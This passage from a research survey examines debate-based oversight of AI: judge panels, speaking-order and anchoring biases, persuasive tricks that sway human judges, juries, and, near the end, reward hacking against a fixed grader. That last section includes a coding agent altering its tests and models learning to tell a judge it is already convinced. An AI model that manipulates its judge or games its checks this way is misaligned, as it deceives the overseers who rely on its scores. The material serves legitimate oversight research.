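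A similar calculation raises a question about D3's results. On average, two of its jurors agreed 89.5% of the time and disagreed 10.5% of the time. In a three-to-two split, six of the ten pairs of jurors disagree. If the majority is right, the average juror is right 60% of the time on that question and the panel 100%, a gain of 40 points, which is two-thirds of the 60% disagreement rate. A four-to-one split gains less relative to its disagreement rate. Voting can therefore improve on the average juror by at most two-thirds of 10.5%, or about 7 points, even if the majority is right in every split.

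Yet five jurors with personas beat one juror with a persona by 10.3 points. Voting does not seem to account for the whole gain. The single juror may have been worse than average, or the two figures may come from different questions.

Assigning roles does not remove shared errors either. If the grader, critic and defender all overlook a fault, none of them will point it out, as happened in the puzzle about blocking points on a grid. A critic that notices something the judge missed can help more than an extra voter would. The judge can check the critic's point, whereas a lone correct vote on a panel is outvoted. But copies of one model with different instructions are likely to miss many of the same things.

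Using different models may reduce the overlap, as AMT-X's designers intended, but it doesn't guarantee much improvement. The best panel in the experiments by Laddha and colleagues combined models from Microsoft and Alibaba and gained only 0.06 points. The researchers think a panel of judges chosen because they make different errors might do better, but choosing them requires knowing which items each judge gets wrong.

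## Reviewing in turn or at the same time

An evaluator who has read an opponent's argument can answer it, but may also be influenced by it. Speaking order can therefore affect which errors the evaluators find and which side wins.

### Who can answer whom

Suppose Ann and Ben argue before a judge for three rounds. In sequential review, Ann opens each round and Ben replies. In simultaneous review, they write at the same time. The table lists which of the opponent's speeches each speaker has read and can answer.

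| Speech | Sequential review | Simultaneous review |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's first | None | None |
| Ben's first | Ann's first | None |
| Ann's second | Ben's first | Ben's first |
| Ben's second | Ann's first and second | Ann's first |
| Ann's third | Ben's first and second | Ben's first and second |
| Ben's third | All three of Ann's | Ann's first and second |

In both designs, Ann can answer Ben's first two speeches but not his third. Ben can answer all three of Ann's speeches in sequential review, but only her first two in simultaneous review. Adding rounds to sequential review doesn't remove Ben's advantage, because he can always answer one more speech than Ann. The advantage matters most in a one-round debate, where Ann can't reply to Ben at all.

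Simultaneous review also makes it easier to detect whether the order of speeches biases a judge. Neither speech in a round responds to the other, so experimenters can show the judge the same debate in both orders. If verdicts consistently change, the order must be the cause. In a sequential debate, swapping the speeches would put replies before the arguments they answer. Experimenters have to run a new debate in which the other side opens, which changes the arguments as well as the order.

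### An advantage for the second speaker

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) compared the two designs on 145 questions, mostly moral dilemmas with some matters of opinion. One question was whether a teacher should ignore cheating by a student who needs to pass an exam. The debaters were o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the judge was a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each debater made three speeches of about 200 words.

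In the sequential debates, each of the six pairs of models debated every question twice, with each model opening once, for a total of 290 debates per pair. If order made no difference, the second speaker would win about 145 of them, and would win 162 or more by luck less than 3% of the time. In five of the six pairings, the second speaker won far more often than chance could explain. The exception was o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash, where o3 won 76% of the debates. In a further breakdown, the second speaker won more than half the debates in every matchup, but clearly more than half in only some.

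Because these questions have no correct answers, the experiment can show that the judge favoured the second speaker, but not that it made more mistakes as a result.

Speaking order may also not explain the whole advantage. The first speaker chose which side to defend after reading a description of a judge whose opinions were meant to clash with its own, and models often changed sides to match those opinions. The real judge was told to be objective and was not shown the description. If the real judge shared the debaters' usual moral views, the first speaker would often have chosen the side that judge found less convincing, leaving the more convincing one to its opponent.

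The judge's verdicts make this explanation plausible. Across the 12 sequential debates on a question, the judge chose the same side 86% of the time on average, whichever model was defending it. If the first speaker had picked the side the judge chose less often on 65% of questions, a hypothetical figure, the second speaker would win about 61% of the debates, or 176 out of 290, even if speaking order had no effect.

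Having each model open once makes the comparison between models fairer, but it does not separate the effect of speaking order from the effect of the side argued. If both models choose the same side when they open, the second speaker gets the other side both times. Questions on which the two models chose opposite sides would provide a cleaner test, because each side would be argued first once and second once.

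The format also affected how persuasive some models looked. In both formats, o3 had the highest Elo score, at about 110 points, but GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash swapped places at the bottom of the ranking. GPT-4o scored −60 in sequential debates and −35 in simultaneous ones, while Gemini 2.0 Flash scored −54 and −88 respectively.

### How average accuracy can hide a bias

In 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, turn order made no significant difference to accuracy on questions with correct answers. This held for tasks with hidden text, tasks with nothing hidden and questions about images. The debaters in this test used their first attempt at each speech, while those in the main experiment used the best of four. Kenton and colleagues concluded that the second speaker's extra reply was unimportant.

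That is a reasonable conclusion about average accuracy, but the judges could still have favoured one speaker. The second speaker defended the right answer about half the time, so a bias towards that speaker would have helped the right answer about as often as it hurt it. For example, suppose a judge would be 75% accurate without a bias. If favouring the second speaker adds 10 points when that speaker is right and subtracts 10 when that speaker is wrong, accuracy is 85% in the first case and 65% in the second, which still averages 75%.

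In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues found that judges often favored whichever answer came first or whichever came second, and more so in debates than in the other protocols. Running debates in both orders did not significantly change accuracy, so they recommend randomizing the order of the answers, which avoids judging every question twice.

Randomising the order of speakers works for estimating average accuracy, but it does not make any single verdict fairer. In many grading systems the order is fixed, and the critic always speaks after the author. A judge who favours the last speaker would then reject more correct answers, or accept more wrong ones if the author spoke last. This bias would not cancel out over many verdicts, so a system with a fixed order needs separate figures for the two kinds of error.

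The size of the bias also depends on the judge. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested AI judges on claims about COVID-19 and the climate. Whether the correct debater spoke first affected GPT-4o's accuracy more than that of Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model. A more capable judge is therefore not necessarily less sensitive to order, and a correction worked out for one judge may not suit another.

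### When speaking first is an advantage

Some experiments have found an advantage for the first speaker instead. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each judged a debate about a detective story in which two AI debaters took turns accusing different suspects. The judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second, so they agreed with the first speaker about 60% of the time whether or not it was right.

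However, there were only four stories, and each kept the same speaking order in every version. The real culprit's accuser spoke first in two stories and second in the other two. The stories in which that accuser spoke first may have been easier. The difference was highly significant (p < 0.001), but that calculation treats the judges as independent evidence and does not account for the small number of stories.

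The first speaker can also have an advantage when there is no judge. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) had one stronger model and two copies of a weaker one discuss multiple-choice questions for four rounds and settle the answer by majority vote. They tested ten combinations of models on four sets of questions.

| | Strong model speaks first | Strong model speaks last |
|---|---|---|
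| Disagreements settled in the strong model's favour | 79.8% | 58.8% |
| Correct final answers | 68.8% | 66.4% |

The first row covers questions on which the strong and weak models gave different answers when working alone and the group chose one of those two answers. Moving the strong model to the end reduced its influence by 21 points but lowered the group's accuracy by only 2.3 points. In either order, the group was still more accurate than the strong model alone, which was right 62.3% of the time.

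Xu and colleagues then instructed the strong model to be less agreeable when it spoke last. It regained 9.6 points of influence, and the group's accuracy rose by 1.6 points. When they also told the weak models to be more agreeable, the strong model gained more influence but accuracy was lower than with the first change alone, so the weak models evidently had something useful to contribute.

Order can also affect how readily a model agrees with another. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), Claude and GPT models gave verdicts on moral questions and tried to reach a consensus. When Claude went first, nearly 90% of their debates ended after one round, compared with 40% when GPT went first. GPT tended to keep its position when both answered at the same time, but to conform when it saw Claude's verdict first. How independent an evaluator seems may therefore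 depend on whether the models answer in turn or at the same time.

These results are compatible with an advantage for the second speaker in other settings. An early speaker can influence what the others write, while a late speaker can leave the judge with an unanswered argument. Debaters with fixed sides cannot give in to each other, so the early speaker's influence should be weaker in their debates. That would help explain why Xu and colleagues found the opposite of what Carro and colleagues found, but it does not explain the result of Liu and colleagues, whose debaters also had fixed sides. Xu and colleagues also cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2026) in which models wrote their views independently, and the views placed later had more influence. Only simultaneous review lets experimenters test the effect of being read last separately from the effect of speaking last.

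### What simultaneous turns cost

Speakers who write at the same time can leave each other's points unanswered. Suppose a debate has three rounds, and in the first a critic says a program sorts its results incorrectly. In the second round, the defender answers this complaint while the critic raises a new one, that the program crashes when given an empty list. The defender can respond to the new complaint in the third round, but the critic cannot reply. If the critic first mentions the empty list in the third round, the judge sees no defence against that complaint.

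One solution is to ban new evidence from the closing speeches. In Liu and colleagues' sequential debates, debaters could reinterpret facts in the last round but not introduce new ones. This rule stops the last speaker from saving a decisive fact for the end, although that speaker can still misrepresent an earlier one.

A critic also needs a finished answer to criticise. If it starts at the same time as the author, it can only work out its own answer. Comparing two independent answers is useful, as in Scale's checker, but a disagreement does not show where the mistake is.

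Many protocols, including BLUEmed and the debates of Elasky and colleagues, therefore mix the two designs. The survey *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026) gives other examples. RedDebate alternates between models writing in parallel and criticising in sequence, while Tree-of-Debate explores several lines of argument in parallel and refines each one in sequence. Other systems choose the speaking order at random, so that no model can dominate by always going first.

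Simultaneous rounds are also faster. Three of them take about as long as three speeches, because the two sides write in parallel, while three sequential rounds take as long as six. Showing the judge both orders reduces the time saved, because the judge has to read every debate twice.

### Seeing an earlier grade

A colleague's grade can also influence a reviewer who has read no argument for it. Researchers call this anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number seen earlier, even an irrelevant one. The usual precaution is blind double grading, in which two graders score the same work without seeing each other's scores.

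*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tests this on AI judges that score one answer at a time from 0 to 5. In the blind condition, the judge sees only the task, the answer and the scoring rubric. In the second condition, the judge is also told that the answer is a revision. In the third, it is told this and shown a score supposedly given by an earlier judge, which is actually a random number below the pass mark. Any difference in results between the second and third conditions must therefore come from the number.

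The paper concludes that seeing earlier scores makes the judge less independent. A random number contains no information about the answer, so a judge that moves its score towards one is making an error. The design does not test high earlier scores, which would be more likely to cause false acceptances.

A real earlier grade is different because it usually contains some information. Following it could make the second grader more accurate, especially if the first grader is better, but the two graders' agreement is then weaker evidence that they are right. Suppose two graders each give the wrong verdict on 20% of answers, and their errors are independent when they grade separately. If the second grader sees the first verdict, suppose it copies that verdict half the time and otherwise judges independently.

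| | Blind | Second grader sees the first verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64% | 72% |
| Both wrong | 4% | 12% |
| They disagree | 32% | 16% |
| Share of agreed verdicts that are wrong | 6% | 14% |

The second grader is right 80% of the time in both cases, so its accuracy alone would not reveal the copying. But when the second copies the first, the two graders agree on a wrong verdict three times as often. They also disagree half as often, which leaves fewer signs that an answer needs another look. Courtroom panels such as CourtEval may have a similar problem, because the critic and defender both see the grader's score.

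However, showing reviewers an earlier review can be better than hiding it if the review describes particular faults they can check, as CriticGPT's criticisms do. A score alone gives them nothing to check. A sensible compromise is for reviewers to record their own verdict, then read the earlier criticism and decide whether to change that verdict. Comparing the two verdicts would also show how often the criticism corrected a mistake and how often it caused one.

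There seems to be little direct evidence on how this compromise compares with blind double grading for AI outputs. A team could test this by randomly choosing some reviewers to grade without seeing the earlier verdict, then comparing their errors with those of the other reviewers. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) uses a similar design for crowdworkers who label texts. Some see no suggestions, while others see AI-suggested labels in one of three forms: an unattributed list, a list marked as coming from AI, or labels already highlighted. A test like this can show whether reviewers' errors depend on seeing an earlier verdict and on how the system presents it.

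## Human judges: prior beliefs, persuasive tricks and juries

Reviewers bring their own opinions to a dispute, so they can lean towards a verdict even without seeing anyone else's grade. *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2026) lists biased judgement and limited expertise among five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI. Debate should help with both, since debaters can supply facts the judge lacks and challenge the judge's mistaken beliefs. But debaters can also exploit the judge's biases. Two experiments from October 2026 tested these possibilities on people.

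### Balancing what judges believe at the start

Carro and colleagues used debates about ten scientific and technological developments, including supersonic aircraft, quantum computers and lab-grown embryo models. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. They wrote simultaneously because, in the team's 2025 experiment, an AI judge had favoured the second speaker.

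For each development, the researchers wrote a true and a false general statement, then ten pairs of specific statements that followed from them. For supersonic aircraft, the true general statement is that people have built them, and the false one is that nobody has built a reliable one. One specific pair concerns American policy in the 1970s. In the true version, the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which constrained an existing market. In the false version, the government paid for exploratory research and lost interest when such flights proved unworkable.

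Each participant chose a general statement, then a specific one, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then read one debate about the specific pair and chose again. The researchers wanted about half of the participants to start with the wrong general belief, so where one group was too large, they removed some of its responses at random.

Without this balance, a debate could look helpful just because it makes people change their answers. Suppose that reading any debate makes 30% of people switch, regardless of its content. If 80 out of 100 people start out wrong, 24 of them switch to the right answer and 6 others switch to the wrong one, so accuracy rises by 18 points. If 50 start out wrong, 15 people switch in each direction and accuracy stays the same. A mixed group also lets researchers count how many people a debate moves from the right answer to the wrong one.

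Of the 507 participants in the experiments, only 92 took part in the main test of debate and 80 in consultancy. The counts in the table are calculated from the percentages Carro and colleagues report.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Right after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Kept a right answer | 34 of 38 | 23 of 41 |
| Corrected a wrong answer | 19 of 54 | 16 of 39 |
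| Average confidence before | 58 | 57 |
| Average confidence after | 68 | 73 |

The improvement with debate was significant (p = 0.028). The study balanced participants on their general beliefs, but 54 of the 92 started with the wrong specific answer. A quarter of the 92 switched answers. Random switching at that rate would have raised accuracy by about 4 points, so the imbalance explains only a small part of the 16-point gain.

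An accuracy of 57.6% is low for a choice between two answers, and with 92 people it is not clearly better than guessing. But these participants gave up only 4 of their 38 initially right answers after the debate, whereas people who guessed would have given up about half. People with a single adviser gave up 18 of 41 and corrected a similar share of their wrong answers, which is roughly what would happen if they often followed an adviser who was wrong half the time. The single adviser also raised people's confidence more than debate did.

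Debate helped most among people who began with the wrong general belief, whose accuracy on the specific question rose from 20.0% to 44.4%. Accuracy among the others rose from 61.7% to 70.2%. Most of the misinformed group still gave the wrong answer after the debate, and neither group was large enough for its gain to be statistically significant on its own.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether people had revised their general belief or only their answer to one question. Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. Those who read the debate on American policy, for example, had to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Participants were right 58.4% of the time, nearly the same as in the main test, and the researchers take this as a sign that the benefit carries over. However, the result was not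 significantly better than guessing, and the difference between the two tests could plausibly be anywhere from −15 to +13 points.

More confident judges were more often right. In a larger pool of people who had read debates, 61% were right overall, compared with 74% of those who reported a confidence of at least 75. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, where judges saw verified quotations, 94% of those who met the same cut-off were right. In the debates read by the larger pool, debaters could state facts, but nothing showed the judge which were real.

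The researchers wrote the statements themselves, and no subject experts checked them. Some are debatable, such as the "true" general statement that 3D printing has enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs. Whether that is true depends on what counts as an organ, so a well-informed person could reject it and be placed in the group with the wrong belief.

### AI judges with an assigned belief

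Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to AI judges. In one version, the judges had no assigned belief. In the other, the researchers told half the judges to hold the true general belief and half to hold the false one. The table gives accuracy before and after the debate, and an asterisk marks a significant change.

| Judge | No assigned belief | Assigned belief |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% → 90.40%* | 51.51% → 52.52% |
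| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% → 95.96% | 52.52% → 53.79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% → 91.33% | 50.25% → 60.10%* |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% → 84.85% | 53.79% → 60.86%* |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% → 78.95% | 52.27% → 50.75% |

Without an assigned belief, Claude Sonnet 4 fell six points, which was not quite significant (p = 0.068). With a single adviser it fell eight points, a significant drop (p = 0.041). The small open model Gemma 3 4B fell much further after a debate, from 72.3% to 47.5%. The paper's title, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, is too strong for these results, because three of the five judges in the table improved significantly in one version or the other.

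The averages for judges with assigned beliefs also obscure opposite changes in accuracy. Debate raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 91% to 93% when it had the true belief and lowered it from 13% to 8% when it had the false one, so the model became more settled in whichever belief it had. With the false belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy also fell, from 17% to 6%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 4% to 20%.

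An assigned belief differs from one a person actually holds. The instructions told the judge to answer authentically from its assigned perspective, but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A judge that sticks to a false belief may be giving more weight to the first instruction. Carro and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which makes the comparison with people much less direct.

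The versions without an assigned belief avoid the problem but leave less room for improvement, because the models already knew most of the answers. Even after losing six points, Claude Sonnet 4 was right far more often than people were after a debate. Asking one of the larger models directly would therefore give more accurate verdicts on these questions than having people judge a debate. The human result is more relevant to questions where no trusted judge knows the answer.

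Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may work best when the debaters are moderately stronger than the judge. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close in ability to Claude Opus 4.5, and the small open models too weak to assess its arguments. But this doesn't fit all of their results. GPT-5.2 was probably at least as close to the debaters as Claude Sonnet 4 was, and it improved. People, whom the researchers expected to be furthest behind the debaters, improved the most. Their other explanation, that debate helps mainly by supplying facts the judge lacks, fits the human result better.

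### Mainstream and sceptical views on COVID-19

Rahman and colleagues studied judgements about COVID-19, a subject on which people have strong opinions. They screened 650 people and selected 34 with mainstream views of the pandemic and 34 sceptics. These judges assessed 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. In each debate, two copies of GPT-4o argued over a claim for three rounds, citing sources, and the judge could question them. The study included 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

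| Judges | Before and after debate | Before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

The abstract describes the improvement as greatest for people with mainstream beliefs, at 15.2 points, which is the difference between their accuracy after debate and after consultancy. For sceptics, the difference was 4.7 points and was not significant. Both groups gained about 7 points from debate compared with their own starting accuracy. The results differ mostly because consultancy, which uses a single adviser, made the mainstream judges less accurate and the sceptics somewhat more accurate.

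Mainstream judges seem to have trusted the adviser more. When it argued against their first answer, they agreed with it in the end about two-thirds of the time, compared with about half the time for sceptics. When the adviser was wrong, mainstream judges who had started with the right answer abandoned it in 60% of sessions, compared with 39% for sceptics. When the adviser was right and the judge was wrong, both groups usually changed their minds (78% for mainstream judges and 72% for sceptics).

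Mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies, where they heard from a single adviser. Rahman and colleagues also compared judges' confidence with their accuracy using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where 0 is perfect. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Always saying 50% would have scored 0.25, better than the judges did after consultancy.

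The experiment is a weaker test of false beliefs than it appears. Before any debate, sceptics were almost as accurate as mainstream judges, so their general views had little effect on their answers. For example, someone who strongly supports masks might reject the true claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer viruses than surgical masks. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, by contrast, the general belief made a difference of about 42 points to people's first answers. The evidence that debate can correct a belief that is misleading someone therefore comes mainly from the 45 people in that experiment who started with the wrong belief.

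Rahman and colleagues later added human judges of climate claims. Across both subjects, debate beat consultancy by 4% to 10%. They also gave some AI judges personas with particular backgrounds and beliefs, and these judges were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 69.8% for AI judges without personas and 70.1% for people. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, however, assigning beliefs greatly reduced the AI judges' accuracy. The results may differ because half of the judges in that experiment had to hold a belief that directly implied the wrong answer.

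### Anchoring, fallacies, jargon and length

In both of these experiments, the two debaters were copies of one model with similar instructions, so neither side had a planned advantage in persuasion. Liu and colleagues gave one side such an advantage in the detective-story debates that their 369 participants judged. One debater accused the real culprit, and the other accused an innocent suspect, the one readers of the story had found most suspicious. Both debaters could use any fact from the story but could not invent facts, and the judges had not read the story.

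In most of the debates, one side used one of four tricks:

- With anchoring, the debater places information so that an early impression shapes how the judge sees everything after it.
- With fallacies, it uses flawed reasoning, such as a false choice between two options or a general claim based on too few cases.
- With jargon, it uses technical or legal language that adds nothing to the argument.
- With extra length, it says more.

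The researchers wrote an ordinary debate for each of four stories. They then rewrote one side's arguments and rebuttals with a trick, twice for each trick and each side, which gave 64 more debates. They used the tricks both for the side accusing the real culprit and for the other side, to separate the effect of a trick from the effect of being right.

On average, verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used a trick (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = 0.002). People chose the first speaker 67% of the time when that speaker used a trick and 50% of the time when the second speaker did. This 17-point gap is the effect of moving the trick from one side to the other, so it is about twice the average shift from giving a trick to one side.

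Liu and colleagues estimated the shift with the model logit P = α + βX, where P is the probability that a judge chooses the first speaker and logit P is the natural logarithm of P / (1 − P). X is 1 if the first speaker uses a trick, −1 if the second speaker does and 0 if neither does. The number α is the first speaker's advantage without tricks, and β measures how much a trick helps. Using a single β assumes that tricks are equally effective for both speakers on this scale.

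| Trick | Shift towards the side using it | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Extra length | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Anchoring | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Jargon | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 |

No single trick had a significant effect, but only about 80 people were due to see each one, too few to reliably detect a shift of this size. The data also do not show that the tricks differ in strength. Extra length had the largest estimated effect, but the debaters who used it also received an additional supporting reason, so judges may have been responding partly to a better case.

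The researchers had also screened the debates. Six AI models judged every version, and the researchers rewrote any version with a trick unless at least one model moved towards the side using it and none moved away. The 8.6 points may therefore overstate the effect of an untested trick. But a model trained to win debates would also drop tactics that failed, so tested tricks may be more relevant. Liu and colleagues told their models which tricks to use and did not study whether models would discover them in training, although Kenton and colleagues saw models learn to tell an AI judge that it was already convinced.

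A more serious limitation is that the opponent could not respond to the trick. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches but left the other side's as they were in the ordinary debate, so when a debater used a fallacy, the opponent's rebuttal still addressed the version without it. Liu and colleagues conclude that presentation can influence judges even when the other side has a chance to respond, but their experiment tested only tricks that nobody pointed out. An opponent who could expose the trick might reduce its effect, or might waste a speech on style instead of presenting evidence.

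After giving their verdicts, the judges answered questions about bias in the debate. Only 30% correctly identified the side that used the trick, and 11% identified which trick it was. Those who identified the side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing the trick may have made them resist it, or they may have been more willing to call a side biased because they had already decided against it.

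Many judges also explained their choice. Those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who focused on other things, such as motive or opportunity. Liu and colleagues suggest asking judges to assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments separately before they decide. This checklist would be easy to test, but the difference in accuracy doesn't show that it would work. There were only four stories, and physical evidence may have been prominent in the ones that were easiest to solve.

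### The case for a jury

If a trick works on some people but not others, several judges may be safer than one. Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata made a theoretical case for this in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (2026). As Carro and colleagues summarise it, a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and diverse juries might reduce that risk.

If a trick fools each juror with probability q, and the jurors' reactions are independent, it fools the majority of a three-person jury with probability 3q² − 2q³. The table gives the results for two hypothetical tricks to show when a jury would help.

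| Share of people the trick fools | One judge | Three jurors | Seven jurors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 22% | 13% |
| 60% | 60% | 65% | 71% |

A jury that votes by majority is less likely than a single judge to be fooled by a trick that works on a minority of people, but more likely to be fooled by one that works on most people. This is a version of Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority votes. Diversity matters because the theorem assumes that jurors react independently, and shared errors limit juries as they limit panels of AI judges. To fool a diverse jury, a dishonest debater has to find an argument that works on most kinds of people, which should be harder than learning the quirks of a single judge.

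It is less clear how jurors should combine their opinions. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists this as an open research problem, and its *Cognitive Science* agenda proposes studying whether discussion helps and whether confident verdicts should count for more. One method would give less weight to a person's less certain choices, and another to people whose confidence poorly predicts their accuracy.

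### Voting and discussion among people

Carro and colleagues tested several of these ideas, including voting. They simulated juries by sorting 216 people who had already judged debates alone into 72 groups of three, each made up of people who had read the same debate. They then calculated what each group would have decided, first by simple majority and then with each vote weighted by the juror's stated confidence. If two jurors with confidence 40 choose one answer and a third with confidence 90 chooses the other, the third juror's answer wins the weighted vote by 90 to 80.

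| Method | Groups right before the debate | Groups right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Confidence-weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Both improvements are significant (p = 0.028). The "before" figures are also group votes, so the gain of 19 points comes from reading the debate, not from voting. In the three experiments that supplied the jurors, about 59% of individual verdicts after a debate were right. Compared with those individuals, voting seems to have added about 4 points and confidence-weighted voting about 7. If three people were each right 59% of the time and their errors were independent, their majority would be right about 63% of the time, which is close to the result for unweighted voting.

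The advantage of weighting by confidence is also small, at 47 correct groups instead of 45, which could easily be chance. Carro and colleagues call it the best of their methods for combining judges, and it did score highest, but the experiment is too small to show that it beats a simple majority.

Groups in which most members started with the wrong general belief were still wrong more often than right. Their confidence-weighted votes improved from 19% to 44% correct, while the other groups improved from 72% to 86%. The jury calculation predicts this when more than half of the jurors share a mistake. Choosing jurors with different starting beliefs would help, but an organiser cannot always know which beliefs matter for a given question.

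Discussion did not measurably improve accuracy. In another experiment, 127 people judged a debate and then talked in online groups of two to four, with a neutral coordinator, for 3 to 10 minutes. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after the debate, though not significantly, and was 62.2% after the discussion. Average confidence rose from 56 at the start to 71 at the end. In a third version, each person discussed the question with two AI models that argued for opposite answers. Accuracy rose from 50.5% to 54.3% after the original debate and to 57.1% after the discussion, but neither change was significant. A vote among people who never met therefore did at least as well as a live conversation.

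### AI juries

AI juries are much cheaper to assemble, so Carro and colleagues could show every debate to panels of three and seven judges. Most panels consisted of copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with assigned beliefs. The true belief had a majority of one in half the panels, and the false belief did in the rest.

With three judges, majority voting rose from 50.5% before the debate to 53.8% after it, and confidence-weighted voting from 52.5% to 55.3%. Neither change was significant, and seven judges did not do significantly better than three. The design makes a large gain unlikely, because a panel's vote depends mostly on how many of its members the researchers told to hold the false belief.

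Discussion made these uniform panels slightly less accurate. When the judges had to agree on an answer, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% (p = 0.022). Most of the drop came from panels where the majority had the true belief, whose accuracy fell from 93% to 82%. Judges in the minority were far more likely to change their answers than judges in the majority (54% against 5%). When the judges didn't have to agree, these rates were 25% and 8%.

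Minority judges with the right answer gave in more often than those with the wrong one. In panels of three, 25.8% of minority judges with the true belief abandoned it, while 17.7% of those with the false belief adopted the right answer. In panels of seven, the rates were 16.5% and 8.6%. Carro and colleagues suggest that this could challenge the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They also give the less troubling explanation that judges committed more strongly to the false belief when told to hold it. In one analysis that accounted for confidence, the difference in three-judge panels was not significant (p = 0.22).

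The results were different for mixed panels, which combined models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and gave them different demographic personas. In panels of seven, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = 0.006), and minority judges with the wrong answer now changed their minds more often than those with the right one. This is the best evidence so far that diversity helps AI juries. However, the panels had been right 61.3% of the time before the debate, so the debate and discussion together gained only 3 percentage points. The researchers changed the models and the personas at once, so either could be responsible. They also did not test voting without discussion in mixed panels, although voting worked best for people.

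### Whether the two experiments conflict

The October experiment by Carro and colleagues suggests that debate moves people towards the truth, while the one by Liu and colleagues suggests that it moves them towards whichever side argues more cleverly. Both can be true because the experiments made different comparisons, and a judge can learn from a debate while still being influenced by how one side presents its case. Carro and colleagues compared people before and after a debate between equally matched sides. Liu and colleagues did not ask for an opinion beforehand, and compared debates in which one side had a trick with debates in which the other side did.

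If a trick worth 8.6 points had helped only the dishonest side in the debates on science and technology, accuracy would have fallen from 57.6% to about 49%, erasing roughly half of the gain from debate. If only the honest side had used it, accuracy would have been about 66%. This is only a rough illustration, since a trick that works in a detective story may be less effective in a dispute about quantum computers. It also ignores the possibility that both sides learn the same tricks, which neither experiment tested.

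The kind of question may matter more than persuasive tricks. In the detective debates, people were right only about 52% of the time overall, close to guessing. Both sides had the same facts and argued about what they meant, and the innocent suspect was a tempting choice. In the debates on science and technology, the honest side could tell the judge something new, for example that Concorde, a supersonic airliner, began commercial service in 1976. A judge who learns a decisive fact needs to rely less on style. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern among the judges who focused on physical evidence. However, the comparison between the experiments is indirect.

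The results conflict most on how much average performance should reassure people. Carro and colleagues point out that their debaters argued for fixed statements, so their experiments measure ordinary performance and not the worst a dishonest debater could do. Voudouris, Witte and Akata consider the worst case crucial, because a debater trained to win would look for the claims and arguments on which judges go wrong. Nobody has shown that a human jury stays accurate against such a debater. The detective debates could provide a first test, since about five people judged each version with a trick. Researchers could group those judges into juries of three, as Carro and colleagues did, and see whether a majority vote reduces the 8.6-point shift. A new experiment could then let the opponent read and answer the trick before the jury votes.

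## Training a model against an opposed grader

A trick that occasionally fools a judge does limited harm when each verdict settles one question, but much more when verdicts serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. There, a model attempts each problem several times, and training makes the attempts that scored best more likely in future, so the model learns to repeat any trick that earns a high score.

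Suppose a judge scores answers that use some trick 0.9 on average and other answers 0.7, and that 1% of answers use the trick at first. Anyone who tested the judge before training would hardly notice the problem. In a simple model of training where each step multiplies the weight of every kind of answer by e^reward, the ratio of answers with the trick to answers without it grows by a factor of e^0.2, or about 1.22, per step. Half of the answers use the trick after 23 steps, and 99% do after 46.

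Kenton and colleagues suspect that strong enough training will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something else prevents it. Using the model as its own judge does not avoid the problem. Zhou (2026) argues in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* that such training wrongly assumes a model's verdict on an answer tracks whether the answer is correct.

Developers still have reasons to use AI judges. Software can check whether code passes its tests, but not whether the code is easy to maintain. A single attempt by an AI agent can also run to millions of tokens, too many for people to grade quickly. Kenton and colleagues expect each generation of models to help train the next, and they worry about what a model learns from the judge's mistakes. A coding agent that earns rewards by altering its tests might learn more generally that the end justifies the means.

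### A solver, a critic and a weaker judge

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues tested whether a critic could prevent this. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems similar to those of AIME, an American school competition. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout training. The judge could solve 66.7% of the test problems on its own. The model in training started slightly below that and soon overtook it.

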